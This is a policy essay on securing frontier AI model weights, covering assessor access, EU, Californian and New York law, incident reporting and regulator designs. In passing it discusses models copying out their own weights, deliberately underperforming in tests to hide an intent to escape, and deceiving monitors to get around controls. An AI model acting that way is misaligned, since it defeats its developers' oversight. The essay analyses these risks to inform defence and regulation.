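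In 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys (a credential that lets a program use a model) and later probed its public-facing systems. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But evaluators such as METR sometimes have much more valuable access. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company provided access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. An intruder who took over such an evaluator's accounts might be able to use several companies' unreleased models at once.

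That would not give the intruder the weights, but it could let them distill from the models' reasoning. OpenAI's redactions in August suggest it was worried about revealing its methods. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30 on intellectual-property grounds.

The simplest way to reduce the conflict is to have assessors work on the developer's premises and machines, where they can question the model, and even retrain it, without receiving a copy of the weights. Under a low egress limit, some kinds of research would be impractical anywhere else. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 16,384 two-byte numbers per token. Recording all of them takes about 3.3 megabytes per token, or 3.3 gigabytes for a text of 1,000 tokens. Sending that record out at one megabit per second would take more than seven hours.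 If the assessors analyse it on site, they need to take out only a few pages of results.

Developers can also give each auditor only the access their task requires. Someone checking the egress limit needs the network's settings but doesn't need to query the model, and someone testing the model's hacking ability doesn't need to know where the encryption keys are. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. The METR investigation is a reason to be cautious about AI summaries, because an unreliable one could hide what the auditor is looking for.

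A developer should treat assessors as insiders, with background checks, approved devices and logs of what they open. But the developer can also see from these logs what the assessors are investigating. One solution is for a small security team to watch the logs for signs of theft without sharing them with the people under assessment.

Six assessors add little risk at a company where 1,000 employees already have similar access, but at one that has cut that number to 20, as some of RAND's experts would like, they increase it by 30%. The objection to outside access will therefore become stronger as security improves, so developers should settle the arrangements for assessors before they design the most restricted systems. But the objection is a poor argument for keeping every assessor out because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, companies already share sensitive information with financial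 auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers under controlled terms.

### Security checks without a safety assessment

A security specialist can do most of the checking of defences against outside thieves without using the model. The specialist needs to know what people or organisations trying to steal the model can do, and whether the defences would stop them. Hacktron, for example, did not need to know whether OpenAI's models were well behaved. A safety assessment matters earlier, when someone decides how much protection the model needs based on how dangerous it would be in a thief's hands.

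Even this kind of check goes out of date as AI improves, because thieves can use AI too. Hacktron's researchers first tried to get into the forum with a version of Claude Opus 4.8, but were stopped by a standard defence that scatters a program's data around the computer's memory. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, which found a way past the defence by the following day. An auditor who had tested the forum with the older model would have passed it, and that result would no longer have been valid within days.

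When the attacker is the guarded model, the checker has to know what the model can do and which tools and credentials it has while working. A network that is secure against a model that writes poor attack code may be vulnerable to its successor, even if no settings have changed. Some of the necessary tests already exist. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of hacking, long unsupervised tasks, deception and attempts to undermine oversight. Security checkers could use results like these to design their own tests.

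It is less clear whether checkers also need to know what the model might want. A checker could assume that the model will try to copy out its weights, much as a nuclear regulator assumes that someone will attack the plant. In Anthropic's formula, that means setting the probability of an attempt to 1 and measuring only the probability that it succeeds. The checker then doesn't have to work out the model's intentions, which is difficult, but the protection may be stronger than necessary. Intentions still matter during testing, because a model that wanted to escape might deliberately do badly. The checker would therefore need a safety researcher to judge whether the model had really tried.

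The same person also has to see both kinds of evidence. METR and Redwood had only the evidence about the agents' behaviour, so they could not estimate how close the agents had come to the weights. Separate safety and security teams could do such a check in future, as long as the safety team shares what the model can do and the security team shares what it can reach.

The findings should also have different expiry conditions. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. A finding about protection against thieves could last until the developer changes its systems substantially or attackers get much better tools. A finding about protection against the model itself should name the model and list its permissions, and it should lapse when the developer trains a more capable version or gives the existing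 one a new password.

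## What the law already requires

Anthropic and OpenAI let outside assessors in voluntarily, but protecting model weights is now partly a legal requirement. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to protect their weights, and California requires large developers to publish how they protect theirs and to follow what they publish. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The three laws differ most in what a developer must report after a theft.

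### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act has special rules for *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, roughly those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. It presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

Article 55(1)(d), in the text published by SpringLex (2024), requires these companies to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. It does not define "adequate" or mention weights. But the European Commission's *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation of the Act, lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and model theft among the dangers, and securing the weights among the ways to guard against them.

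Most of the detail is in a voluntary document, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI). Until the EU adopts a formal standard, companies may rely on the Code to show that they comply with Article 55. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 but has to prove it another way. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds the same pattern for misuse generally, with few requirements in the Act and extensive ones in the Code.

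Each signatory must write a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders, as well as outsiders without state backing, and must take account of the model's current and expected capabilities. The Code does not specify whether it must also cover foreign intelligence services. The company therefore decides which attackers to defend against beyond this minimum, whereas in nuclear security the state decides. But the company must explain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, how its defences meet the goal and how far they match guidance such as RAND's.

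An appendix, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, lists the measures a signatory should take for unreleased weights. They include:

- a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights, with alerts if anyone copies them to a device the company does not manage
- encryption in storage and in transit, with decryption only into temporary memory
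- confidential computing "as appropriate"
- limits on the rate of output from any software that can reach the weights
- a check at least every six months on which people and programs have access
- background checks on staff and contractors who could read or change the weights
- sandboxes around models, to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration
- checks for tampering in the training data

A company can replace any of these with another measure that achieves the same objective. The list nearly matches the set of controls that help against both thieves and models. Its last item covers integrity, which RAND's study left out.

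The Code also treats AI models as potential insiders. It defines "insider threats" as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources, and gives self-exfiltration as an example. The definition also includes senior managers, senior researchers and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and it makes no exception for sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's decision to put sophisticated insiders out of scope is therefore hard to reconcile with the Code, and the AI Office would have good grounds to ask about it.

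Under an exemption based on added harm, a model needs none of this protection if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This is sensible when the model is weaker at everything, but less so when it does worse on most tests and is unusually good at designing viruses. A regulator should compare dangerous abilities separately, or a specialised model could lose its protection because it scores poorly in mathematics.

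### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to fix a problem and impose fines (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A Commission spokesman said in September that it could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

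The office has begun to use the mildest of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests about the summer's hacking incidents. The office sent these after deciding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The questions were about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

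Staffing may limit how much the office can check beyond paperwork. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Testing an egress limit in one company's data centres could occupy several of them for weeks.

Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers what happened in July, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and that the Act defines a "provider" as someone who places a model on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that made up most of the agents in the attack.

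The Commission's guidelines suggest that Article 55(1) covers at least some internal models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes the guidelines' rule that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run. Anything the company later develops from that run counts as the same model, whether before or after release, and the duties in Article 55(1) last for the whole lifecycle. An unreleased version of a model already on sale would therefore be covered. A model from a separate pre-training run that the company never intends to sell may not be, and some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed keeping such models in-house.

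### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). That threshold is ten times the EU's. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

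SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers theft and tampering, including by insiders, and it applies before release, so SB 53 avoids the EU's uncertainty about internal models. But the law doesn't specify a level of protection, so a company could comply with this part of the law by accurately describing weak defences and maintaining them as described.

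SB 53 does not name self-exfiltration, but it covers closely related behavior in two places. The framework must address models that circumvent oversight during internal use, and the law lists "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one way a model can create a catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that a model is an "internal party", but the Code's definition makes that argument unnecessary in Europe.

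The developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services incident reports and quarterly summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so the risk of embarrassment probably matters more to the developer than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. After negotiations with the governor, the legislature used the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) to replace the RAISE Act's text with one close to California's. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The clause on securing weights and the thresholds for computing and revenue are the same as California's.

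New York and California differ more on enforcement. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive reports, and large developers will pay its running costs. The penalty rises to as much as $3 million for repeat violations. The office can also make its own rules and consider additional reporting requirements, whereas California's emergency office has no comparable general power. Using a financial regulator may help, since its staff already supervise companies that have to keep secrets, though the department will need to hire people who understand AI.

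Both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that targets state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

### The export control that never took effect

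The US government once treated weights as a controlled good. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which added the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations to the list of controlled exports. The framework exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, which resembles the exemption in the EU's Code.

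A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, with exceptions for companies based in close American allies. Developers had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the department announced it would rescind the framework and told its officials not to enforce it. Older export rules still restrict help with weapons of mass destruction, including help that involves software, but they do not single out model weights.

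The withdrawn export control limited where a lawful owner could send copies of model weights, for instance to a data centre in a country whose government might seize them. It was more like the conditions nuclear suppliers attach to a sale than the guards around a plant. It would have been worth having to control such transfers, but thieves do not apply for export licences, so it could not have replaced a duty to protect the copies that stay in the country.

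Two federal bodies have expertise in the subject. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its job is to test models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons under voluntary agreements with developers, and to help write voluntary standards. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It also advises companies on security, and its 2024 guidance on deploying AI systems recommends keeping weights in tightly isolated storage.

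Neither mandate included the power to inspect a private developer's defences or require it to report a theft. The NSA probably knows more than anyone else in the government about the foreign spies who might steal weights, but its role is to advise AI companies. A Senate bill introduced in September 2026 would, if passed, create a safety board that could impose penalties, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

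### Britain and China

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. It is meant to become the basis of an international standard for baseline security. AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists protecting and monitoring AI assets among the code's recommendations.

China's rules for generative AI impose reporting duties, but for events other than weight theft. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) describes a 2023 measure that requires companies to promptly stop any illegal content or model misuse they detect and inform the authorities. Chinese companies must also report incidents under general cybersecurity and data laws, often quickly, and those laws might cover a break-in that reached a model's weights.

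### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must comply | Protection for weights | Self-exfiltration named | Enforcer | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market | "Adequate" protection; the Code lists measures | Yes, in the Code | AI Office | Safety, with theft as one route to harm |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Whatever the company's published framework describes | No | Attorney General | Safety |
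| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers active in New York | As in California | No | Attorney General and a new state office | Safety |
| US export control of January 2025 (withdrawn) | Exporters of the most advanced closed weights | A licence before sending weights to most countries | No | Commerce Department | Trade and non-proliferation |

None of these rules treats weight security as both a safety measure and a way to prevent diversion. The rules that bind developers today treat it as a safety measure, and the export control that treated weights as a strategic good is no longer in force. This is partly an accident of politics, since the control was dropped along with a much larger framework that also limited chip sales. A government that wants to keep weights from a rival state currently has to rely on laws written to prevent accidents and misuse.

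### A theft followed through each set of rules

Suppose an American developer with offices in San Francisco and New York sells several models in Europe and has signed the EU's Code. It also has a stronger model, trained with more than 10^26 operations, that only its staff use. On 1 February 2027, its security team discovers that an intruder has copied the stronger model's weights. Nobody has been hurt, and the thief has made no demands.

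In Europe, the developer's reporting duties may depend on whether the internal model shares a pre-training run with a model already on sale. If it does, the Commission's guidelines treat the two as one model. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", so the AI Office should receive a report by 6 February. The developer then has to send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If the internal model came from a separate run, the developer could argue that the Act does not apply and that it has no obligations to the AI Office.

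Even in the first case, a lawyer could argue that the Code's deadlines don't apply. They apply when the "involvement" of a company's model led to the breach, and a stolen model may only have been sitting in storage. But the brackets in "(self-)exfiltration" suggest that the drafters meant to include theft by people. The Commission could remove the doubt with one sentence of guidance.

California's SB 53 does not require a developer to report the theft of its model weights unless someone has been killed or injured, because it counts the exfiltration of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York's law has the same condition. Both laws also require developers to warn the authorities within 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death. Because of the injury condition, this duty does not apply when criminals have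 stolen a dangerous model but the theft has not yet hurt anyone.

Both laws forbid the developer from making materially misleading statements about how it follows its framework, but it may stay silent in public. It would probably report the theft to the FBI, since theft of trade secrets is a federal crime, but neither the withdrawn export control nor an agreement with CAISI would require it to. Securities and personal data laws might require other notices, depending on whether the theft affected investors or customers.

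Suppose the thief uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, a patient dies on 1 May, and the developer learns the same day that its stolen model was responsible.

| Authority | Deadline after the theft alone | Deadline after the death |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, if the model shares a run with one on sale | 6 February | 11 May for the death |
| EU AI Office, if it does not | Disputed | Disputed |
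| New York's new office | None | 4 May |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | None | 16 May |

In this case, New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline both fall more than three months after the developer discovered the theft. If the stolen model began with a six-month lead over open-weight models and that lead shrank steadily, the thief has by then had about three-quarters of the total advantage. This timeline also assumes that the developer learns immediately that its model was involved in the death, but it cannot monitor a stolen copy and might never find out.

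The result can change if the model copies itself out. Both state laws also count it as a critical safety incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, even if no one is hurt. The laws exclude tests designed to provoke such behaviour, but deceiving monitors during an ordinary hacking exercise might still count. A model that escaped by deception could therefore trigger a report within 72 hours in New York. No report would be triggered if a foreign intelligence service took the same file, or if the model copied itself out through an open network connection without deceiving anyone.

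California's legislature could easily close this gap by deleting the words about death and bodily injury from the clause on weights, so that any unauthorised copying became reportable. New York's office may be able to do something similar by making a rule, though a developer could challenge a rule that went beyond the law's definition of an incident. Few people should ever have access to a leading model's weights, and unauthorised copying of them is never minor. This answers the main objection, that developers would have to report minor breaches too. Reporting would also do the company little harm, since both states already keep incident reports out of public records.

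## Choosing who sets the standard and who checks it

If California and New York closed their reporting gap, the authorities would learn that a model's weights had gone. Someone still has to decide beforehand how well developers must guard them. People who call for "a regulator" often run three jobs together:

- **Deciding which models need protection, and how much.** This requires an estimate of what a thief would gain and of what the model could do by itself.
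- **Writing the security requirements.** A level such as SL4 has to become rules about buildings, chips, staff and outgoing data.
- **Checking compliance.** Someone has to find out whether the controls exist and whether they hold.

Even deciding which models to cover takes judgement. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals to governments published in June, would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Bill text from Senator Warner's office (2026) instead defines coverage by ability, including any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk. Covering models that could be modified suits weight security, because a thief can retrain a stolen model.

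A June 2026 executive order is narrower. According to CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access*, the government will test models' hacking ability and ask for up to 30 days' early access to those that qualify. A model that was very good at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking could fail to qualify.

### What the job requires

A body that sets or checks the standard has to know who might steal weights and how. Intelligence agencies hold much of that knowledge, and most of it is classified. The body also has to understand the models. In the United States, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026 and had agreements with every major American developer, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Those agreements are voluntary, so CAISI cannot compel a company to cooperate.

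Independence matters too, both from the companies and from anyone whose job is to promote them. CAISI is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department, which exists partly to help American business grow. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes proposals to give CAISI a legal footing and a larger budget, to take it out of NIST, or to move it to another department.

Finally, other countries have to trust the result, since their hospitals and banks use the same models. Their governments cannot tell whether an unpublished standard is strong. The White House finished a framework for testing models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it barred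 developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Few organisations understand both attackers and AI models. When Lackner and Kara brought nuclear security specialists and AI developers together in 2025, they found that the two groups had had little contact and that each needed the other's expertise. They were studying AI-assisted attacks on nuclear sites, but a regulator for model weights would also have to combine security and AI expertise.

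### What nuclear regulators have learned

The NRC regulates both safety and security at American civil nuclear plants. Congress created it in the 1970s by breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NRC's rules describe one design basis threat for sabotage and another for the theft of material usable in weapons. Plant owners must be able to defeat the attackers described, whose details are secret. At least once every three years, a mock attack force tries to reach enough vital equipment at each power plant to cause a serious accident.

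An AI regulator could follow the NRC in naming the attacker that companies must defend against and testing their defenses realistically. But a long-standing NRC rule excuses nuclear plant owners from defending against enemies of the United States, including foreign governments, because that is the state's job. The most dangerous weight thieves are foreign intelligence services. The NRC is therefore a good precedent for SL3 but a poor one for expecting a company to reach SL4 or SL5 without government help.

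When the NRC strengthened its requirements after the attacks of September 2001, the staff who assessed the threat also collected the industry's comments on it. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that this created the appearance of industry influence and recommended that a different office collect the comments.

Britain has combined more functions in one regulator. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), set up in 2011 and made an independent statutory body in 2014, covers safety, security and nuclear safeguards. Before 2007, the security inspectors worked in the government's trade department, apart from the safety inspectors. But a government department, not ONR, describes the attacker that sites must plan for, and ONR judges whether each site's security plan is good enough.

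In 2024 a court fined Sellafield Ltd, the state-owned company that runs Britain's largest nuclear site, £332,500 after ONR prosecuted it for computer security failures between 2019 and 2023. ONR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited them. A joint regulator can evidently punish weak computer security before it causes an accident, though these failures had gone on for four years.

Japan's experience is less encouraging. After the Fukushima disaster, Japan made a new Nuclear Regulation Authority responsible for safety, security and nuclear safeguards. In September 2020 the authority's staff learned that a worker at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant had entered the main control room with a colleague's identity card. The commissioners who run the authority did not hear about it until January, and in the meantime they endorsed the operator's fitness to run the plant.

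No country has tried both arrangements under the same conditions, so these cases show only what can happen. A joint regulator seems better able to settle conflicts between safety and security, as the NRC did over locked doors in 1983, but it still needs a rule about who must tell whom.

### Five designs

The ratings below are judgements, and they assume that each design has whatever law it needs.

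| Design | Knowledge of attackers | Understanding of models | Power to compel | Independence from companies | Trust abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safety regulator | Weak unless intelligence agencies share | Strong | Strong | Strong with its own budget | Moderate |
| A national security agency | Strong | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Safety body sets the level, security body the means | Strong | Strong | Strong if one body holds the power | Strong with its own budget | Moderate |
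| Private standards, accredited auditors | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Weak if companies choose the auditor | Moderate |
| International core, national regulators | Moderate | Moderate | Depends on each country | Strong | Strong |

### One safety regulator

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is the fullest American plan for a single regulator. A federal body would set minimum standards, test models and inspect companies' practices, with a standing team like the one that supervises the largest American banks. Private firms could eventually help check *compliance*, meaning whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but only the government would judge *adequacy*, meaning whether that framework is good enough. According to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024),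 a now-defunct bill from December 2024 would also have created a single AI Safety Review Office and made developers follow cybersecurity standards.

A single regulator is most likely to spot a problem that involves both safety and security, such as the one OpenAI's separate teams missed before the attack on Hugging Face.

A safety regulator might treat theft as a side issue. ARI lists five kinds of risk that every framework must address: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and autonomy. Self-exfiltration would fall under autonomy, but weight theft by people is not on the list. ARI would let the regulator add risks, so it could make weight security the sixth. The regulator would also need staff with security clearances and a right to see intelligence agencies' threat assessments. With these, it could learn most of what it needs to know about attackers,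 but not how to imitate them in a test.

Anthropic's framework also relies on a single unnamed agency and treats security more lightly than safety. For safety, independent evaluators would publish their own assessments of the risks from biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research. For security, each developer would run a programme "scaled to the consequences of compromise", test its own defences, and tell the agency what categories of weakness it had found and whether it had fixed them. The agency could ask for detailed documents. Anthropic supports trials of government-run attack exercises "as the field matures", but proposes no minimum level of protection.

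An egress limit could therefore get an independent review as a defence against loss of control, but only the company's own test as a defence against spies. Anthropic benefits from that flexibility, since it admits that its security falls short of what is needed. But its definition of a reportable incident is better than California's, because it includes any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights, even if no one has been hurt. If the thief started with a six-month lead that shrank steadily, about 16% of the total advantage would be gone by the 15-day reporting deadline.

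### A national security agency

Feldman and colleagues want the federal government to take responsibility for the leading developers' security. A much milder bipartisan bill before Congress, from Senator Mark Kelly, would have the NSA write a guide to protecting weights, controlling network access, reducing insider threats and countering espionage, according to PYMNTS. A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would instead have the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, test advanced models and develop protocols for containing them.

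The case for these agencies is strongest at SL4 and SL5. A company can't learn from public sources how a foreign service plans its most important operations, and it can't investigate a job applicant as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers to vet their staff properly. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend exercises in which intelligence agency teams test AI developers' security. These would be the closest equivalent to the NRC's mock attacks, and the attackers would be skilled enough to stand in for a foreign state.

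But an agency that hunts foreign spies might pay little attention to a model copying itself, and few foreign governments would rely on a certificate from the NSA. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because intelligence agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret so that they can use them. It might know of a flaw in a developer's network and not tell the developer.

The agency could contribute its knowledge without being the regulator. It could write guidance, as in Kelly's bill, and run attack exercises under another body's authority. This would keep most of the advantages of putting one security agency in charge.

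### Safety sets the level, security sets the means

In a split design, a safety body decides that a model needs SL4 and that its developer must treat the model as a possible insider threat. A security body lists the measures this requires and updates the list as attackers improve. The people who judge the danger then don't bargain over the cost of each measure, much as the GAO wanted at the NRC.

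*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) comes closest to this. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together set hazard levels for AI and the protections each level requires, and would publish the levels within six months. Federal examiners based inside the companies would test whether each model's protections matched its risk and guarded it against theft. The proposal gives the agencies both tasks jointly and does not specify which agency decides when they disagree.

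Several other proposals would have NIST work on the requirements. Banerjee and Aarne recommend voluntary NIST frameworks with concrete guidance on protecting AI systems. Draft legislation from the House Science Committee (2026) would have a federal director evaluate and improve defences against tampering, data leaks, model extraction and attacks through suppliers, also through voluntary agreements. NIST is a natural choice to write the standard because it already maintains the control catalogue on which the SL5 draft builds. It would need the NSA's knowledge of attackers, and a regulator to make the standard binding.

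The agencies also have some practice working together. Models that developers submit to the US government go to a group called TRAINS, which CAISI oversees. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, TRAINS draws on the NSA and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security.

A developer would have to wait for two bodies, which is a serious drawback when companies release models every few months. But the bodies can do most of the work before the model exists. If the security body keeps a current list for every level, the safety body only has to choose a level and add conditions for that model. Threats that each body considers the other's responsibility are a harder problem.

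### Private standards and accredited auditors

"Private" can describe the standard, the checker or both. The SL5 draft is a private standard, although its acknowledgments include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former NSA cybersecurity director. Part of the checking would also be private, because a company's own chief security officer or site manager would accredit its protected buildings. A government agency makes that decision for rooms holding official secrets. People outside the company could not rely much on its own accreditation.

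Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme to certify outside auditors. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would oversee them, modelled on the board that supervises the auditors of American public companies. The nonprofit could withdraw accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. Brundage and colleagues argue that using private auditors would avoid relying entirely on governments' expertise and speed.

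This design has the most political support. In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws that set up systems to certify AI evaluators and register AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Later that month, the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump that commits the companies to outside auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. In Congress, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have CAISI certify private verifiers to audit whether developers meet the act's transparency requirements, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

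The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would give verifiers a bigger role. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, explains that the bill sorts developers into three tiers and requires annual independent audits from the middle tier. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, the top tier would have to retain a licensed verifier to assess whether its protections achieve "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation. Whoever decides what is acceptable in effect sets the standard, and ARI would never delegate that decision.

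The main objection is that an auditor who offends one of the roughly five frontier developers may lose a fifth of the market. The nuclear industry has faced a similar conflict of interest. In 2004 its trade association hired the security company Wackenhut, which guarded about half of the plants, to supply the mock attackers for NRC exercises. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups argued that the government must set binding standards because companies can't be trusted to write their own.

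The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that government checks could be faster and more independent while there are so few developers. It is criticizing an OpenAI blueprint that assumes a new industry of private assessors. The expected workload supports this criticism. Checking five developers for ARI's five risks would take 25 examinations per cycle, or 30 with weight security added, which a well-funded agency could manage.

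Private auditors can still add capacity if companies do not control who audits them. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. In the last phase of ARI's plan, the developer would choose one verifier for each risk and the government would assign another. Both are good ways to check compliance, but they don't justify letting the industry set the standard.

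### An international core with national regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify countries' regulatory systems instead of inspecting companies. National regulators would oversee developers, and member countries would restrict trade in AI with uncertified countries. Earlier that year, OpenAI's leaders had suggested something like an IAEA for superintelligence that could inspect systems and set security requirements.

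A shared minimum standard would be valuable because developers rent computing in many places and a thief needs to breach only the least secure one. It would also remove the temptation for countries to use lax rules to attract data centres.

Foreign inspectors, however, would be well placed to spy, because someone who knows where a company stores its weights and which defences failed the last test has most of what an attacker needs. Having inspectors certify national regulators rather than companies reduces this danger, since they would examine a country's rules and procedures and would not need to know how any company's network is laid out. China and the United States might refuse even that. Allies could start smaller by agreeing on what each security level means and accepting one another's certificates.

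For a single country, the split design looks best. The safety body would hold the legal power, and assigned auditors would add capacity. The design also has to handle two awkward cases.

### When each body leaves escape to the other

Suppose a model copies its weights to an outside server while trying to finish a task. The safety body sees a failure of network security. The security body sees no spy, criminal or disloyal employee, and concludes that the fault lies in the model's training. Neither acts, because each has a reasonable argument that the problem belongs to the other.

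The existing documents already differ in the threats they cover. ARI's list includes loss of control but not theft, while the SL5 draft still lacks measures specific to misaligned models. The draft's construction rules for a protected building also depend on whether the developer is guarding only against theft or also against sabotage and "autonomy threats". A security body can't choose the right rules until someone has told it which of these threats to guard against.

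Anthropic's phrase "unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights" would help to close the gap, since it applies whether a thief or the model itself takes the weights. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, also helps because its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from storing a model as well as from using it.

One body must also be responsible by default. The safety body is the better choice because it will know what the model can do and how its developer trained it. Every report should reach both bodies at the same time, and the security body should have to respond even if no human attacker was involved. Under this rule, OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have reached safety specialists as well as the people who could repair the service. The rule would duplicate some work and produce some false alarms, but these would do much less harm than a leak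 that nobody investigates.

### When the protector wants the weights

A government may protect weights from foreign spies and also want them for its own hackers, soldiers or police. The agency that can best guard the weights might also be the one that can most easily take them. If the government broke a promise about how it would use them, that would be diversion.

Some proposals come close to combining the two roles. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require the Energy Department to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization", if tests suggest that superintelligence is likely, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. ARI says the Trump administration was already regularly holding back model releases in August 2026 without specifying its criteria.

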